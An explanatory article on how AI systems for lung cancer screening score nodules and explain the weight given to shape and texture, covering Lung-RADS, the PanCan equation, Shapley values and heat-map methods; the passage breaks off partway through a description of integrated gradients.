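# How AI systems for lung cancer screening explain the weight they give to nodule shape and texture

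## Lung nodules, screening reports and AI scores

Lung cancer screening means scanning people who feel well but are at high risk because of their age and smoking history. The scan is a low-dose CT, a three-dimensional X-ray image of the chest that uses less radiation than a standard CT. Radiologists search it for nodules, which are small, roughly round spots in the lung up to 30 mm across, and decide which ones need further examination. Artificial intelligence (AI) software now assists with both tasks. Some systems give a nodule a malignancy score, a number for how likely it is to be cancer, and some also give a reason, such as a spiky edge or partly solid texture. The reason can be wrong even when the score is correct, and checking the reason takes different evidence from checking the score.

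Screening of this kind reduces deaths from lung cancer but produces many false alarms. CT shows spots only a few millimetres wide, and long-term smokers have many of them, including scars, traces of old infections and small lymph nodes. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of lung cancer prediction models*, put the number of Americans with at least one nodule on CT each year, in screening or by chance, at about 1.57 million, and cite a figure that 95% of indeterminate nodules are benign. The share of cancers can be even lower. Antonissen and colleagues (2025), in *External Test of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Risk*, pooled the first-round scans of three European screening trials, in which 180 of 7,794 nodules (2.3%) were malignant. Biopsy, the removal of tissue to examine under a microscope, remains the reference test, but it carries a risk of injury and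 occasionally of death. For most nodules, doctors mainly have to decide how long to wait before the next scan.

### How a report describes a nodule

A radiologist's description starts with the nodule's size, which is the average of its long and short axes in millimetres, followed by its texture. A solid nodule is dense enough to hide the blood vessels that run through it, a ground-glass nodule is a haze through which the vessels still show, and a part-solid nodule has a dense portion inside such a haze. The margin is the nodule's border, which may be sharp or blurred. Spiculation means thin spikes that radiate from the edge into the surrounding lung, and lobulation means rounded bulges in the outline. The report also gives the nodule's location (cancers are more common in the upper lobes) and, if an older scan exists, its growth. Radiologists call visual features such as texture and spiculation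 "descriptors", and use "morphology" for everything about a nodule's visible form except its size.

Nodule descriptors differ in how well they predict cancer. In *Semantic CT features and differentiation model*, Kalsi, Linton-Reid and colleagues (2026) describe a strong correlation between spiculation and primary lung cancer, but call the link between lobulation and cancer poorly validated.

In the United States the description leads to a category in Lung-RADS, a scheme that fixes what happens next. The American College of Radiology's *Lung-RADS 2022* (2022) is the version in force; the American College of Radiology's *Lung-RADS* page lists it as the current release, and *Lung-RADS v2022 Update* (2025) notes that it left the size thresholds of its predecessor unchanged. For a nodule on a person's first scan, the main rules are these:

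| Category | Estimated share of people screened | Solid nodule | Part-solid nodule | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | under 6 mm | under 6 mm overall | scan in 12 months |
| 3 | 9% | 6 to under 8 mm | 6 mm or more, solid part under 6 mm | scan in 6 months |
| 4A | 4% | 8 to under 15 mm | 6 mm or more, solid part 6 to under 8 mm | scan in 3 months |
| 4B | 2% | 15 mm or more | solid part 8 mm or more | further tests, possibly biopsy |

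Another 39% fall into category 1, with no nodules or only clearly benign ones. Growth, defined as an increase of more than 1.5 mm in mean diameter within 12 months, can override these thresholds. A solid nodule of 8 mm or more that has grown by that much goes into category 4B. Pure ground-glass nodules below 30 mm, however, stay in category 2 even if they grow.

Texture therefore matters a good deal, because it determines which thresholds apply. Margin and outline matter much less. A solid nodule against the lung's lining stays in category 2 up to 10 mm if it has smooth margins and an oval, lens-like or triangular shape. A radiologist can move a category 3 or 4 nodule into category 4X when additional findings raise suspicion, and spiculation is the first example listed. Fewer than 1% of people screened are in category 4X. The document does not mention lobulation, though its list of examples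 is open-ended. On a first scan, a 7 mm solid nodule is therefore in category 3 whether its outline is smooth or lobulated, and a 5 mm one stays in category 2 even if it is spiculated, because only nodules that already qualify for category 3 or 4 can move to 4X.

Spiculation can also influence the assessment of category 4B nodules, for which the American College of Radiology encourages radiologists to consult the PanCan model (also called Brock). *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol* lists spiculation as one of the nine inputs to this risk equation. Otherwise, the official category mostly leaves out information about a nodule's edge. Software that gives weight to the edge may be useful, but a radiologist cannot check its reason by looking at the category.

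### What the software scores

The 2026 review *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* separates three tasks for AI in screening. A detector finds and marks nodules. A nodule scorer takes a nodule that a person or detector has marked and estimates whether it is malignant. A whole-scan model, such as Sybil, estimates a person's future risk of lung cancer from the entire image and doesn't need a marked nodule.

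A system's task limits what its explanation can be about. A detector has no cancer score to explain. For a system that scores individual nodules, "part-solid texture" is at least the right kind of explanation. A model that scores the whole scan may have responded to emphysema (lung tissue destroyed by smoking) or to something else far from any nodule, so an explanation about one nodule's edge could leave out most of what produced the score. Some research systems combine these tasks. *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025) tests a system that both detects and diagnoses nodules, and reports its accuracy per patient.

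Studies in this field often report the AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen benign case. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of cancer. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has about −2.2, and 1% has about −4.6. Many risk models use this scale because it lets them add up the effects of separate inputs and then convert the total into a probability.

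An AUROC depends on the test cases as much as on the model, and for nodules this is mainly because of size. Tushar, Adamo and Rubin (2026), in *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks*, ranked nodules by diameter alone, with no image analysis, and got an AUROC of 0.86 on one screening dataset and 0.73 on another. A model can therefore get a high AUROC on an ordinary screening population while doing little more than measuring nodule size.

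Antonissen and colleagues tested a deep learning model (a neural network that learns from the images) on scans from the Danish, Italian and Dutch-Belgian screening trials. The model had been trained on scans from the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), a large American trial. Across all 4,146 participants, it reached an AUROC of 0.94 for cancers diagnosed at any time during screening. The PanCan equation reached 0.93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference was larger among nodules of 5 to 15 mm, where decisions are hardest, with the network reaching 0.90 and PanCan 0.86. With the threshold set low enough to catch every cancer diagnosed within a year, the network classed 68.1% of the benign cases in this group as low risk, compared with 47.4% for PanCan.

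Then the researchers matched each of the 180 cancers with two benign nodules of similar size. The network's AUROC fell to 0.79 and PanCan's to 0.60.

This is the study's most informative result on shape and texture. Because the cancers and benign nodules in the matched set are equally big, ranking them by size should do hardly better than guessing. A model that reaches 0.79 must therefore rely mostly on something other than size, and an image model can use everything visible in and around the nodule. PanCan still had its other inputs, including age, texture and a yes-or-no entry for spiculation, but reached only 0.60. The network therefore probably extracts information from the image that those few inputs do not capture. The result does not identify that information, which could include spikes and part-solid texture, but also the vessels that run into the nodule, its position in the lung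 and the state of the tissue around it.

A second comparison with radiologists used entries from LUNA25, a public competition in which teams built nodule scorers from 555 malignant and 5,608 benign NLST nodules. Peeters, Obreja and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking of AI and Radiologists for Indeterminate Lung Nodule Malignancy Risk Estimation*, tested the entries on 156 cancers and 312 size-matched benign nodules from three European trials, all between 5 and 15 mm, and picked the entry with the highest AUROC. On 300 of those nodules, that entry had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with an average of 0.70 for 65 radiologists. At the radiologists' false-positive rate, it correctly classified 12% more of the malignant nodules.

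According to LUNA25's *Reader Study* page, the radiologists had the scan, the patient's age and sex, and the nodule's volume and diameter. They had no earlier scan, so they could not assess growth, which is often decisive in practice. The comparison also slightly favours the AI, because the organisers chose the winner by its performance on the test set from which they drew the 300 nodules. The close match between 0.78 and 0.79 is not independent confirmation, because the two studies share researchers, and *Designing UNICORN* (2026), which describes a related benchmark, indicates that LUNA25 also used nodules from the Danish trial. Radboudumc's *AI estimates cancer risk in difficult lung nodules better than radiologists*, from the institute behind the competition, calls for prospective studies before routine use. Still, the case that image models extract useful information beyond a nodule's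 diameter looks fairly solid.

### Where the words come from

To describe what a model uses with a term such as "spiculated", developers need scans in which people have rated spiculation. The datasets with cancer diagnoses are poorly suited to this. Tushar and colleagues used two of them: the public LUNA25 set, with 6,163 nodules (9.0% malignant), and the Duke Lung Cancer Screening dataset (DLCS), with 2,487 nodules from one American hospital system (10.6% malignant). For the descriptors, they had to use a third collection, LIDC-IDRI, which most work on describable nodule features also uses.

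LIDC-IDRI holds 1,018 CT scans of 1,010 patients from seven American centres. *Relationship between pulmonary nodule malignancy and surrounding pleurae, airways and vessels* (2021) describes the two rounds in which up to four chest radiologists read each scan. Each radiologist first worked alone, then reviewed the case again with the others' anonymised marks on view. For every nodule of 3 mm or more, they drew an outline and rated eight descriptors: subtlety (how easily the nodule escapes notice), internal structure, calcification, sphericity, margin, lobulation, spiculation and texture. Most of these have a five-point scale. A ninth rating, "malignancy", also runs from 1 to 5 and records the radiologist's opinion of how likely cancer was. A model trained to predict this rating therefore learns to predict what radiologists suspect. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Interpretable Lung Cancer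 Diagnosis with Nodule Attribute Guidance and Online Model Debugging*, call the rating especially subjective because pathology does not confirm it. The 2021 study could assemble only 113 patients with a definite diagnosis.

The readers often disagreed on whether there was a nodule to rate. *DICOM re-encoding of volumetrically annotated Lung Imaging Database Consortium (LIDC) nodules* counts 6,859 annotations on 2,651 distinct nodules, or about 2.6 of a possible four per nodule. *Measuring Interobserver Disagreement in Rating Diagnostic Characteristics of Pulmonary Nodule* computed the average disagreement for each descriptor, where 0 means identical ratings. It was 0.14 for texture, 0.16 for spiculation, 0.19 for lobulation and 0.23 for subtlety, the highest of any descriptor. The spiculation figure probably makes readers look somewhat better at judging spikes than they are, because most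 nodules likely have none and most readers rate them that way.

Studies that correct for such easy agreement use kappa, a statistic that is 0 when readers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Nair, Bartlett and colleagues (2018), in *Variable radiological lung nodule evaluation leads to divergent management recommendations*, showed 69 nodules to 107 radiologists from 25 countries and found a kappa of about 0.36 for spiculation. All 107 agreed that 13 of the nodules had no spikes, but they did not unanimously report spikes in any nodule. Agreement on texture was higher, with a kappa of 0.65, although 33 radiologists called one nodule ground-glass, 71 called it part-solid and three called it solid. Kalsi and colleagues had nine radiologists read 30 cases and found kappas of 0.51 for spiculation and 0.27 for lobulation, but the patients had had an earlier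 cancer and often had larger lesions than screening finds.

*Density homogeneity as a crucial CT indicator* reports better agreement, with a kappa above 0.80 for spiculation and 0.77 for lobulation in solid nodules under 10 mm. Its three readers worked as a team and may well have shared conventions that 107 strangers did not. Agreement this high therefore seems possible within a group, but that doesn't mean the radiologists who labelled a training set would agree as closely with the one who later reads the software's output.

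LIDC-IDRI's ratings for spiculation and lobulation are also inconsistent. The Cancer Imaging Archive, which distributes the collection, warns that participating sites used different rating systems for these two descriptors in about 100 of the first 399 cases. A March 2010 correction adds that earlier documentation had reversed the scales, and that 1 actually means none and 5 means marked. According to the same notice, the inconsistency between sites "still remains to be corrected". The reversed scale still appears in the literature. *Measuring Interobserver Disagreement* lists 1 as marked, although this does not affect its analysis, which uses only the differences between readers. The more recent *Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation* (2026) uses the correct scale, with 1 as absent.

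An explanation that cites spiculation depends on the direction of the rating scale. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict spiculation on the reversed scale and feeds the result into a cancer score. The score need not become less accurate, because training would give that input the opposite sign. But the printed explanation would label smooth nodules as spiculated.

### Faithful and plausible reasons

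A 9.7 mm nodule in a 74-year-old man from the European test set shows why the explanation printed with a risk score matters. The nodule turned out to be a squamous cell carcinoma, a common type of lung cancer. The deep learning model put the risk at 32.3% and the PanCan equation put it at 3.2%, according to a picture caption in Healthcare in Europe's *Lung cancer screening*. In log-odds, those are −0.7 and −3.4.

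If the software had printed "lobulated outline increased the score" beside its 32.3%, a radiologist who saw bulges on the scan might have found the explanation convincing. That would make it plausible, but it would be faithful only if the bulges had actually raised the model's score. One way to test this is to edit the scan so that the outline is smooth, keep the nodule's size, density and surroundings the same, and run the model again. A score well below 32.3% would support the explanation, while an unchanged score would mean it was false as an account of the model, even though the man had cancer and the nodule had bulges.

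A radiologist might also dismiss a faithful explanation as nonsense, for example if the score depended on a patch of damaged lung beside the nodule and the explanation included this. Checking whether an explanation is faithful requires testing the model, because a biopsy shows only what the nodule was, and a radiologist's agreement shows only that an expert finds the explanation plausible.

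## What it means for a feature to carry weight in a score

"Spiculation was weighted heavily" could mean at least three things. It could mean that the model multiplies its spiculation input by a large fixed number, called a coefficient, for every nodule. It could mean that spiculation contributed a lot to this nodule's score, compared with a baseline such as the average nodule. Or it could mean that the score would fall if the spikes were absent and everything else stayed the same. One of these can be true of a nodule while another is false, so nobody can test the statement until it is clear which one is meant.

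### One patient, two nodules

The PanCan equation is simple enough to check all of these claims by hand. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds up the results and treats the total as log-odds. Its developers fitted it to 7,008 nodules from 1,871 people in a Canadian screening study. *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol* lists British guidelines and England's lung health checks among its users, and notes that the equation leaves out growth, which therefore carries no weight in its scores.

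*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence generated Brock score to determine malignancy risk* (Long, Balassone and colleagues, 2026) describes a 70-year-old woman with emphysema and a family history of lung cancer. She has a single 13 mm nodule that is part-solid, spiculated and in an upper lobe, and the PanCan equation gives her a risk of 62%. The table shows how the equation produces that figure, using the coefficients restated in *External validation and recalibration of the Brock model* (Winter, Aberle and Hsu, 2019). The last column is for an otherwise identical nodule that is 5 mm wide.

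| Input | Term in the equation | 13 mm nodule | 5 mm nodule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −6.7892 | −6.79 | −6.79 |
| Age | 0.0287 × (age − 62) | +0.23 | +0.23 |
| Female sex | 0.6011 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Family history | 0.2961 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Emphysema | 0.2953 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Texture | 0.377 if part-solid, −0.1276 if ground-glass | +0.38 | +0.38 |
| Upper lobe | 0.6581 | +0.66 | +0.66 |
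| Number of nodules | −0.0824 × (number − 4) | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Size | −5.3854 × (√(10/mm) − 1.5811) | +3.79 | +0.90 |
| Spiculation | 0.7729 | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| Total log-odds (before rounding) | | +0.48 | −2.41 |
| Risk | | 62% | 8.2% |

The size term is easy to get wrong because Winter and colleagues print a plus sign before 1.5811 in their main text and a minus sign in a footnote. Only the minus sign gives 62%. Since 1.5811 is √(10/4), the size term is zero for a 4 mm nodule and increases for larger ones.

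Without spiculation, the total for the 13 mm nodule falls by 0.77, from 0.48 to −0.29, and the risk falls from 62% to 43%. The total for the 5 mm nodule falls by the same amount, but the risk only falls from 8.2% to 4.0%. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds always multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by the same factor, which is about 2.2 here, but the effect on the probability depends on the starting risk. The curve that converts log-odds into probability has a slope of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a risk of 50% and about 0.04 at a risk of 4%. The 13 mm nodule is near the steepest part of the curve, so its difference of 19 percentage points is about the most that spiculation can add in this equation.

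A smaller change in probability can matter more than a larger one. Guidelines suggest thresholds of 5% and 10% for acting on such scores, according to Nomenoğlu, Fındık and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiency of pulmonary nodule risk scoring systems in Turkish population*. The spikes move the small nodule across the 5% threshold, while the large nodule is far above it with or without them.

### Large compared with what?

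The coefficient for spikes, 0.77, is the largest for any yes-or-no input in the equation, ahead of upper-lobe location and female sex, and twice the coefficient for part-solid texture. It is harder to compare with the coefficients for age and size, which depend on the units used. Age has a coefficient of only 0.029, but that is per year, so a 27-year difference in age adds as much to the score as spikes do. Size has by far the largest coefficient, but it applies to a transformed scale that means little to a reader.

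Coefficients also depend on the data used to estimate them. Winter and colleagues re-estimated all of PanCan's coefficients on 7,879 nodules from the NLST. The coefficient for spiculation rose from 0.77 to 1.46 (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.83). The coefficient for part-solid texture fell from 0.38 to 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.61 to 0.64), so it could plausibly be positive or negative. With the refitted coefficients, the woman with the 13 mm nodule would have a risk of about 37%, or 12% if the nodule had no spikes.

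Yet the two versions rank the NLST nodules almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.905 for the original and 0.901 for the refitted one. Equations with the same nine inputs can therefore perform alike while differing by a factor of nearly two in how much weight they give to spikes. If a developer reports only accuracy, readers can't tell which of these equations the software uses.

Reading habits may explain part of the difference. Radiologists recorded spiculation in 13.1% of the NLST nodules and only 2.8% of the PanCan nodules, although the NLST nodules were also larger on average (6.9 mm compared with 4.1 mm). How size enters the equation probably matters too. Winter and colleagues fitted two further versions, both with a spiculation coefficient of 2.07. Their size coefficient of 0.10 suggests that they use plain millimetres. Both versions also include smoking history, but a likely reason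 for the higher spiculation coefficient is that a cruder size term leaves more of the variation in risk for spiculation to explain. The Mayo model, an older equation meant for nodules found by chance, has a spiculation coefficient of 1.04, according to *Use of PET/CT to aid clinical decision-making*, and gives more weight to a previous cancer outside the chest (1.34).

Spiculation's contribution to a nodule's score depends on the baseline. Compared with a nodule that has no spikes, the contribution is the full 0.77. Compared with the average PanCan nodule, it is 0.7729 × (1 − 0.028), or 0.75. If the baseline is the average cancer in the NLST data, where 72% of the malignant nodules were spiculated, the same spikes contribute only 0.22, because most of those nodules have them too. A smooth nodule would get −0.55 on that baseline, and the software could print "absence of spiculation lowered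 the score".

The baseline can also be one particular nodule. Long and colleagues give the same woman an alternative nodule with a risk of 6%, which is 8 mm wide, ground-glass, smooth and outside the upper lobes. It differs from the 13 mm nodule by 3.23 in log-odds. Size accounts for 1.30 of this, spiculation for 0.77, location for 0.66 and texture for 0.50. Size counts for less than twice as much as spiculation in this comparison. When the baseline is the equation's own zero point of 4 mm, size counts for nearly five times as much as spiculation in the 13 mm nodule, but only slightly more in the 5 mm one. A ranked list of reasons for the 5 mm nodule's score would put spiculation almost level with size, even though removing the spiculation changes the risk by only four percentage points.

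Each feature's contribution to a score can be calculated exactly even when the score predicts cancer poorly. Nomenoğlu and colleagues applied PanCan to 351 patients who had had surgery for a nodule. For the 52 nodules of 10 mm or less, its AUROC was 0.54, little better than chance. Surgeons had already chosen to operate on these patients, so the result is weak evidence of how well PanCan works in screening.

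### Sharing out a score with Shapley values

PanCan makes contributions easy to calculate because each input adds its amount regardless of the others. In many other models, a feature's effect depends on which other features are present. For example, a rule might give a nodule one point if it is spiculated, part-solid or both. If a nodule has both features, removing either one leaves the score unchanged because the other still earns the point. Testing the features by removing them one at a time would therefore give each a contribution of zero, although together they account for the whole score.

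The Shapley value, a method from game theory, deals with such cases by adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one adds when its turn comes. Under the imaginary rule, spiculation adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.5, and the same goes for texture. For a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

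The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in the set. v(S) is the model's average score when the features in S have this nodule's values and the remaining features vary. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The Shapley values of all the features add up to this nodule's score minus the average score. SHAP, a widely used software package, calculates or approximates these values. The features can be any inputs that can be included or left out, even whole nodules in a scan.

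The woman's two nodules illustrate the averaging, with the 5 mm nodule without spikes (4.0%) as the baseline and the 13 mm nodule with spikes (62%) as the case to explain. Spikes add 4.2 percentage points if they are introduced before the increase in size and 19.0 if they are introduced after it, so their Shapley value is the average, 11.6 points. Size adds 38.8 or 53.6 points, depending on the order, and its Shapley value is 46.2 points. The two values add up to the whole difference of 57.8 points. In log-odds, the order does not matter, and the values are 0.77 for spikes and 2.89 for size. Readers therefore need to know which scale a printed contribution uses in order to interpret it.

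For an additive model, the long formula shrinks to a short one. Suppose the score is β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, and the features outside S vary as they do across the whole dataset, so that each contributes its coefficient times its average value μ. Adding feature i to any set S replaces βᵢμᵢ with βᵢxᵢ and leaves the rest of the sum alone. The second bracket in the formula is then βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) for every S, and since the fractions add up to 1,

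φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives a feature's SHAP value in a linear model as its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and the average. The same calculation gave 0.75 for the woman's spikes compared with the average PanCan nodule. For size, the value used is √(10/diameter in mm), not the diameter itself. SHAP therefore adds nothing to PanCan beyond what simple arithmetic provides. It is more useful for models such as large sets of decision trees, where the effect of spikes may depend on size, texture and all the other features.

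### When spikes and size occur together

The definition of v(S) leaves open how the remaining features should vary. Interventional Shapley values draw them from the whole dataset, while conditional Shapley values draw them only from nodules that match this one on the features in S. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) notes that the two approaches agree when features are uncorrelated. Size and spiculation are probably correlated. In the NLST data of Winter and colleagues, the cancers averaged 18 mm and 72% were spiculated, while the benign nodules averaged 6.6 mm and 11% were spiculated.

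An extreme example shows how much the answers can differ. Let size be 1 for a large nodule and 0 for a small one, and let spiculation be 1 if present and 0 if absent. Half the nodules are large and spiculated, and the other half are small and smooth. The model's score equals the size value, with no term for spiculation. The average score is 0.5 and a large, spiculated nodule scores 1, leaving a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two features.

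| Features set to this nodule's values | Average score, conditional | Average score, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| size | 1 | 1 |
| spiculation | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two averages differ only in the row for spiculation alone. All spiculated nodules are large, so the conditional average is 1. The interventional average combines spiculation with large and small sizes equally often, which gives 0.5. Under the conditional approach, each feature adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each gets 0.25. Under the interventional approach, size adds 0.5 in either position and spiculation adds nothing, so size gets 0.5 and spiculation gets 0.

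The conditional result would let software report "spiculation raised the score" for a model that cannot detect spikes. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the general problem, in which two highly correlated features receive similar Shapley values although the model depends on only one of them. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum had argued for the interventional approach in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). They reasoned that finding out what a feature does in a model requires setting its value, because observing the value also brings in everything that tends to accompany it. They pointed out that SHAP's software approximated the conditional averages in its theory with unconditional ones, and they thought the theory should have used unconditional averages too.

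The main objection to interventional values is that they depend on nodules that don't exist. In the example, the average of 0.5 for spiculation alone comes partly from small, spiculated nodules, which never occur. This is harmless when the model ignores spiculation. But suppose another model gives the same scores to all real nodules and a score of 10 to a small, spiculated one. The interventional average for spiculation alone is now 5.5, and the Shapley values for a large, spiculated nodule become 2.5 for spiculation and −2 for size. No test on real nodules could tell the two models apart, yet their explanations are very different. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) raises this objection and warns that someone could deliberately adjust a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs to get the explanations they want.

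Small spiculated nodules do exist, and size and spiculation are far from perfectly correlated, so the strength of the objection depends on how many such nodules the training data contained. PanCan is well protected either way, because an additive equation can't respond strangely to one particular combination of features. A flexible model trained on a few hundred cancers could do so much more easily.

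*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compared interventional and conditional values on linear models. Interventional values were the better guide to changing a model's prediction by changing its inputs. Conditional values were better at finding the true causes in biological data when the model was sparse, meaning that training had pushed many coefficients to zero and could leave one feature standing in for several correlated ones. Interventional values recovered more of the true causes when the model spread its coefficients over correlated features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes a similar distinction, with interventional values for debugging a model and conditional values for measuring how well a feature predicts under the observed data. It also shows that specialists still disagree, since some prefer conditional values for risk management because interventional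 values can depend on impossible inputs.

A radiologist who reads "spiculation raised the score" presumably wants to know what the software used, and interventional values suit that question. Conditional values suit a researcher who wants to know which visible features tend to go with high scores, because spikes are a good sign of a high score even if the model only measures size. The direct way to test the claim that the score would fall without the spikes is to set spiculation to 0, leave size unchanged and run the model again. In the example the score stays at 1, so the claim is false.

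### Features measured from the scan

A radiologist enters the value for spiculation in PanCan, but automated software has to get it from the image. The software can use a neural network to predict the descriptor, or it can calculate it. In the second approach, a segmentation program marks which voxels (the small boxes that make up a CT scan) belong to the nodule. Other software then measures the marked region, a classifier turns the measurements into a score, and SHAP divides the score among the measurements.

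Sphericity is a typical measurement. For a nodule with volume V and surface area A, it is

ψ = π^(1/3) × (6V)^(2/3) / A

which is the surface area of a sphere with the same volume, divided by the nodule's own surface area. A perfect sphere has a sphericity of 1 and every other shape has less. Spikes lower it because they add a lot of surface and little volume. But a perfectly smooth, egg-shaped nodule that is twice as long as it is wide also falls short, at about 0.93, so "low sphericity raised the score" is not the same reason as "spikes raised the score".

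Sphericity also depends on how a program measures the nodule's surface. If it adds up the outer faces of the voxels, a sphere of radius r gets an area close to 6πr² instead of 4πr², however fine the scan, and a sphericity of about 0.67 instead of 1. Many programs therefore wrap a mesh of small triangles around the nodule and measure the mesh's area.

Choi, Dahiya and Nadeem (2022), in *CIRDataset*, used such a mesh to find the spikes themselves. They resampled a segmented nodule to cubic voxels and built the mesh. Then they mapped the mesh onto a sphere and compared each triangle's area before and after, taking the logarithm of the ratio. A spike's large surface is squeezed into a small patch of the sphere, and in their convention its triangles get negative values. The software sorted the spikes into spiculation (sharp), lobulation (curved) and other, and an expert checked the results. The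 dataset covers 956 nodules, 883 of them from LIDC-IDRI.

A score that relies on segmentation can account for a nodule's spikes only if the segmentation includes them, and most segmentation programs smooth them away. Choi and colleagues used the Jaccard index to measure this problem. The index divides the volume that two outlines share by the volume that either of them covers, so 1 is a perfect match. On validation cases, a U-Net, a common type of segmentation network, scored 0.54 for whole nodules but only 0.20 for the spikes. Voxel2Mesh, a network that produces a mesh directly, scored 0.61 for whole nodules and 0.48 for the spikes. A developer who compared only the whole-nodule figures would miss most of the difference between the two networks.

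Choi and colleagues then extended Voxel2Mesh to outline the nodule, label its spikes and predict cancer in one system. Its AUROC was 0.79 on 72 nodules with a confirmed diagnosis, and 0.73 on 73 nodules from a collection that matched benign and malignant cases by size. They present the labelled spikes as more closely tied to what radiologists report than a heat map is. However, the system predicts cancer from 96 learned numbers for each of 1,000 points on the mesh, not from the labels. These numbers come from the same process that finds the spikes, but a labelled spike beside a high score doesn't prove that the spike raised the score.

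SHAP starts from the measurements and cannot detect errors in them. Suppose a segmentation program smooths away the spikes on the woman's 13 mm nodule, and PanCan receives a 0 for spiculation. The calculated risk is then 43% instead of 62%, and spiculation contributes −0.02 compared with the average PanCan nodule. This explanation accurately describes the calculation, because the equation treated the nodule as smooth. But a radiologist who looks at the scan will see a spiculated nodule and an explanation that gives spiculation almost no weight.

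Errors in measuring size can be even larger. Long and colleagues cite a study in which measurements of small lesions varied by up to 20% on scans less than 15 minutes apart. The size of the woman's 5 mm nodule would contribute 0 to the log-odds if it were measured at 4 mm and 1.56 if it were measured at 6 mm. That range is twice the contribution of spiculation, so a difference of 1 mm can determine which of the two comes first in a list of reasons.

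Developers can also give an equation inputs that differ from those its coefficients were fitted to. PanCan uses the longest diameter. For a nodule of 13 by 9 mm, entering the 11 mm average from a Lung-RADS report instead would lower the log-odds by 0.41, more than half of the 0.77 that spiculation adds. *Malignancy risk estimation of pulmonary nodules in screening CTs* defines spiculation as net-like strands of tissue density along the nodule's border. Its coefficient was fitted to a radiologist's yes-or-no judgment and may not suit a program's count of sharp points on a mesh.

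Long and colleagues, several of whom work for Qure.ai, tested PanCan using nodule measurements from the company's qCT software. The software segments each nodule, measures its size and uses a neural network to classify texture and spiculation. The patients were 239 people with cancer and 239 with benign nodules from the NLST. PanCan had an AUROC of 0.72 with the software's measurements and 0.76 with the radiologists' entries, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). At a threshold of 5%, PanCan caught 69% of the cancers with the software's measurements, compared with 57% with the radiologists' entries, but correctly cleared only 65% of the benign cases, compared with 82%.

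Both versions used the same equation and clinical information, so all of the disagreement came from how the software and the radiologists had recorded the nodules. For 27% of the patients, one version's score was above the 5% threshold and the other's was below it. The study doesn't separate the effect of spiculation from that of size or texture, but some of the disagreement arose before shape was considered. The software found 3.4 nodules per patient, while the radiologists had recorded 1.7. Each additional nodule lowers PanCan's log-odds by 0.08, but it also adds another chance of a high score, because the study kept each patient's highest. The radiologists had recorded a non-calcified nodule of more than 4 mm in each of another 15 patients, but these patients got a score of zero because the software had found no nodule, had measured the nodule at under 4 mm or had classed every nodule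 as calcified.

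## Heat maps that attribute a score to regions of the scan

The PanCan equation starts from named inputs such as size and spiculation. A neural network that reads the scan directly takes only voxels as input, so developers usually explain its score with a heat map, also called a saliency map. The map gives each region of the scan a number and shows it as colour over the image, often from blue for low values to red for high ones. Occlusion, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and attention are common ways to make such a map. They calculate different things, so their maps of the same nodule can look quite different.

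### Occlusion

The most direct method covers part of the scan and runs the model again. If f(x) is the score for scan x, and x_b is the same scan with block b covered, the attribution of the block is

A(b) = f(x) − f(x_b)

A positive value means that the score fell when the software removed the block. The software repeats the test once for every block in the scan.

Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, applied occlusion to a deep learning model for lung cancer screening. They give the example of a cube 128 voxels wide, covered one block of 4 × 4 × 4 voxels at a time. The cube holds 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 blocks, so the map has that many values and needs that many model runs, plus one on the uncovered scan.

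The time needed to compute the map depends on the network. Ali, Iftikhar and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification*, measured 44 milliseconds per run for their nodule scorer on a laptop's graphics processor. At that speed the map would take 24 minutes. Moving the block one voxel at a time would give a finer map but require 125³ runs, nearly two million, which would take about a day for one scan.

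Like removing inputs one at a time, occlusion can miss features that substitute for each other, such as spikes on opposite sides of a nodule. The material that fills the covered block can also change the score. Air inside a solid nodule looks like a cavity, and soft tissue beside the nodule looks like part of it. The map can't separate the effect of adding this material from the effect of removing what was there.

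### Integrated gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the score changes as one voxel gets slightly brighter. Software can calculate it for all voxels at once by working backwards through the network, which is far quicker than covering blocks. But the gradient at the actual scan can be misleading. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 as a spike's brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1 as the brightness rises to its maximum of 1. The gradient at full brightness is zero, even though the spike accounts for the whole score.

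Integrated gradients solve this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline image x′, such as a black one, to the scan x. The attribution of voxel i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

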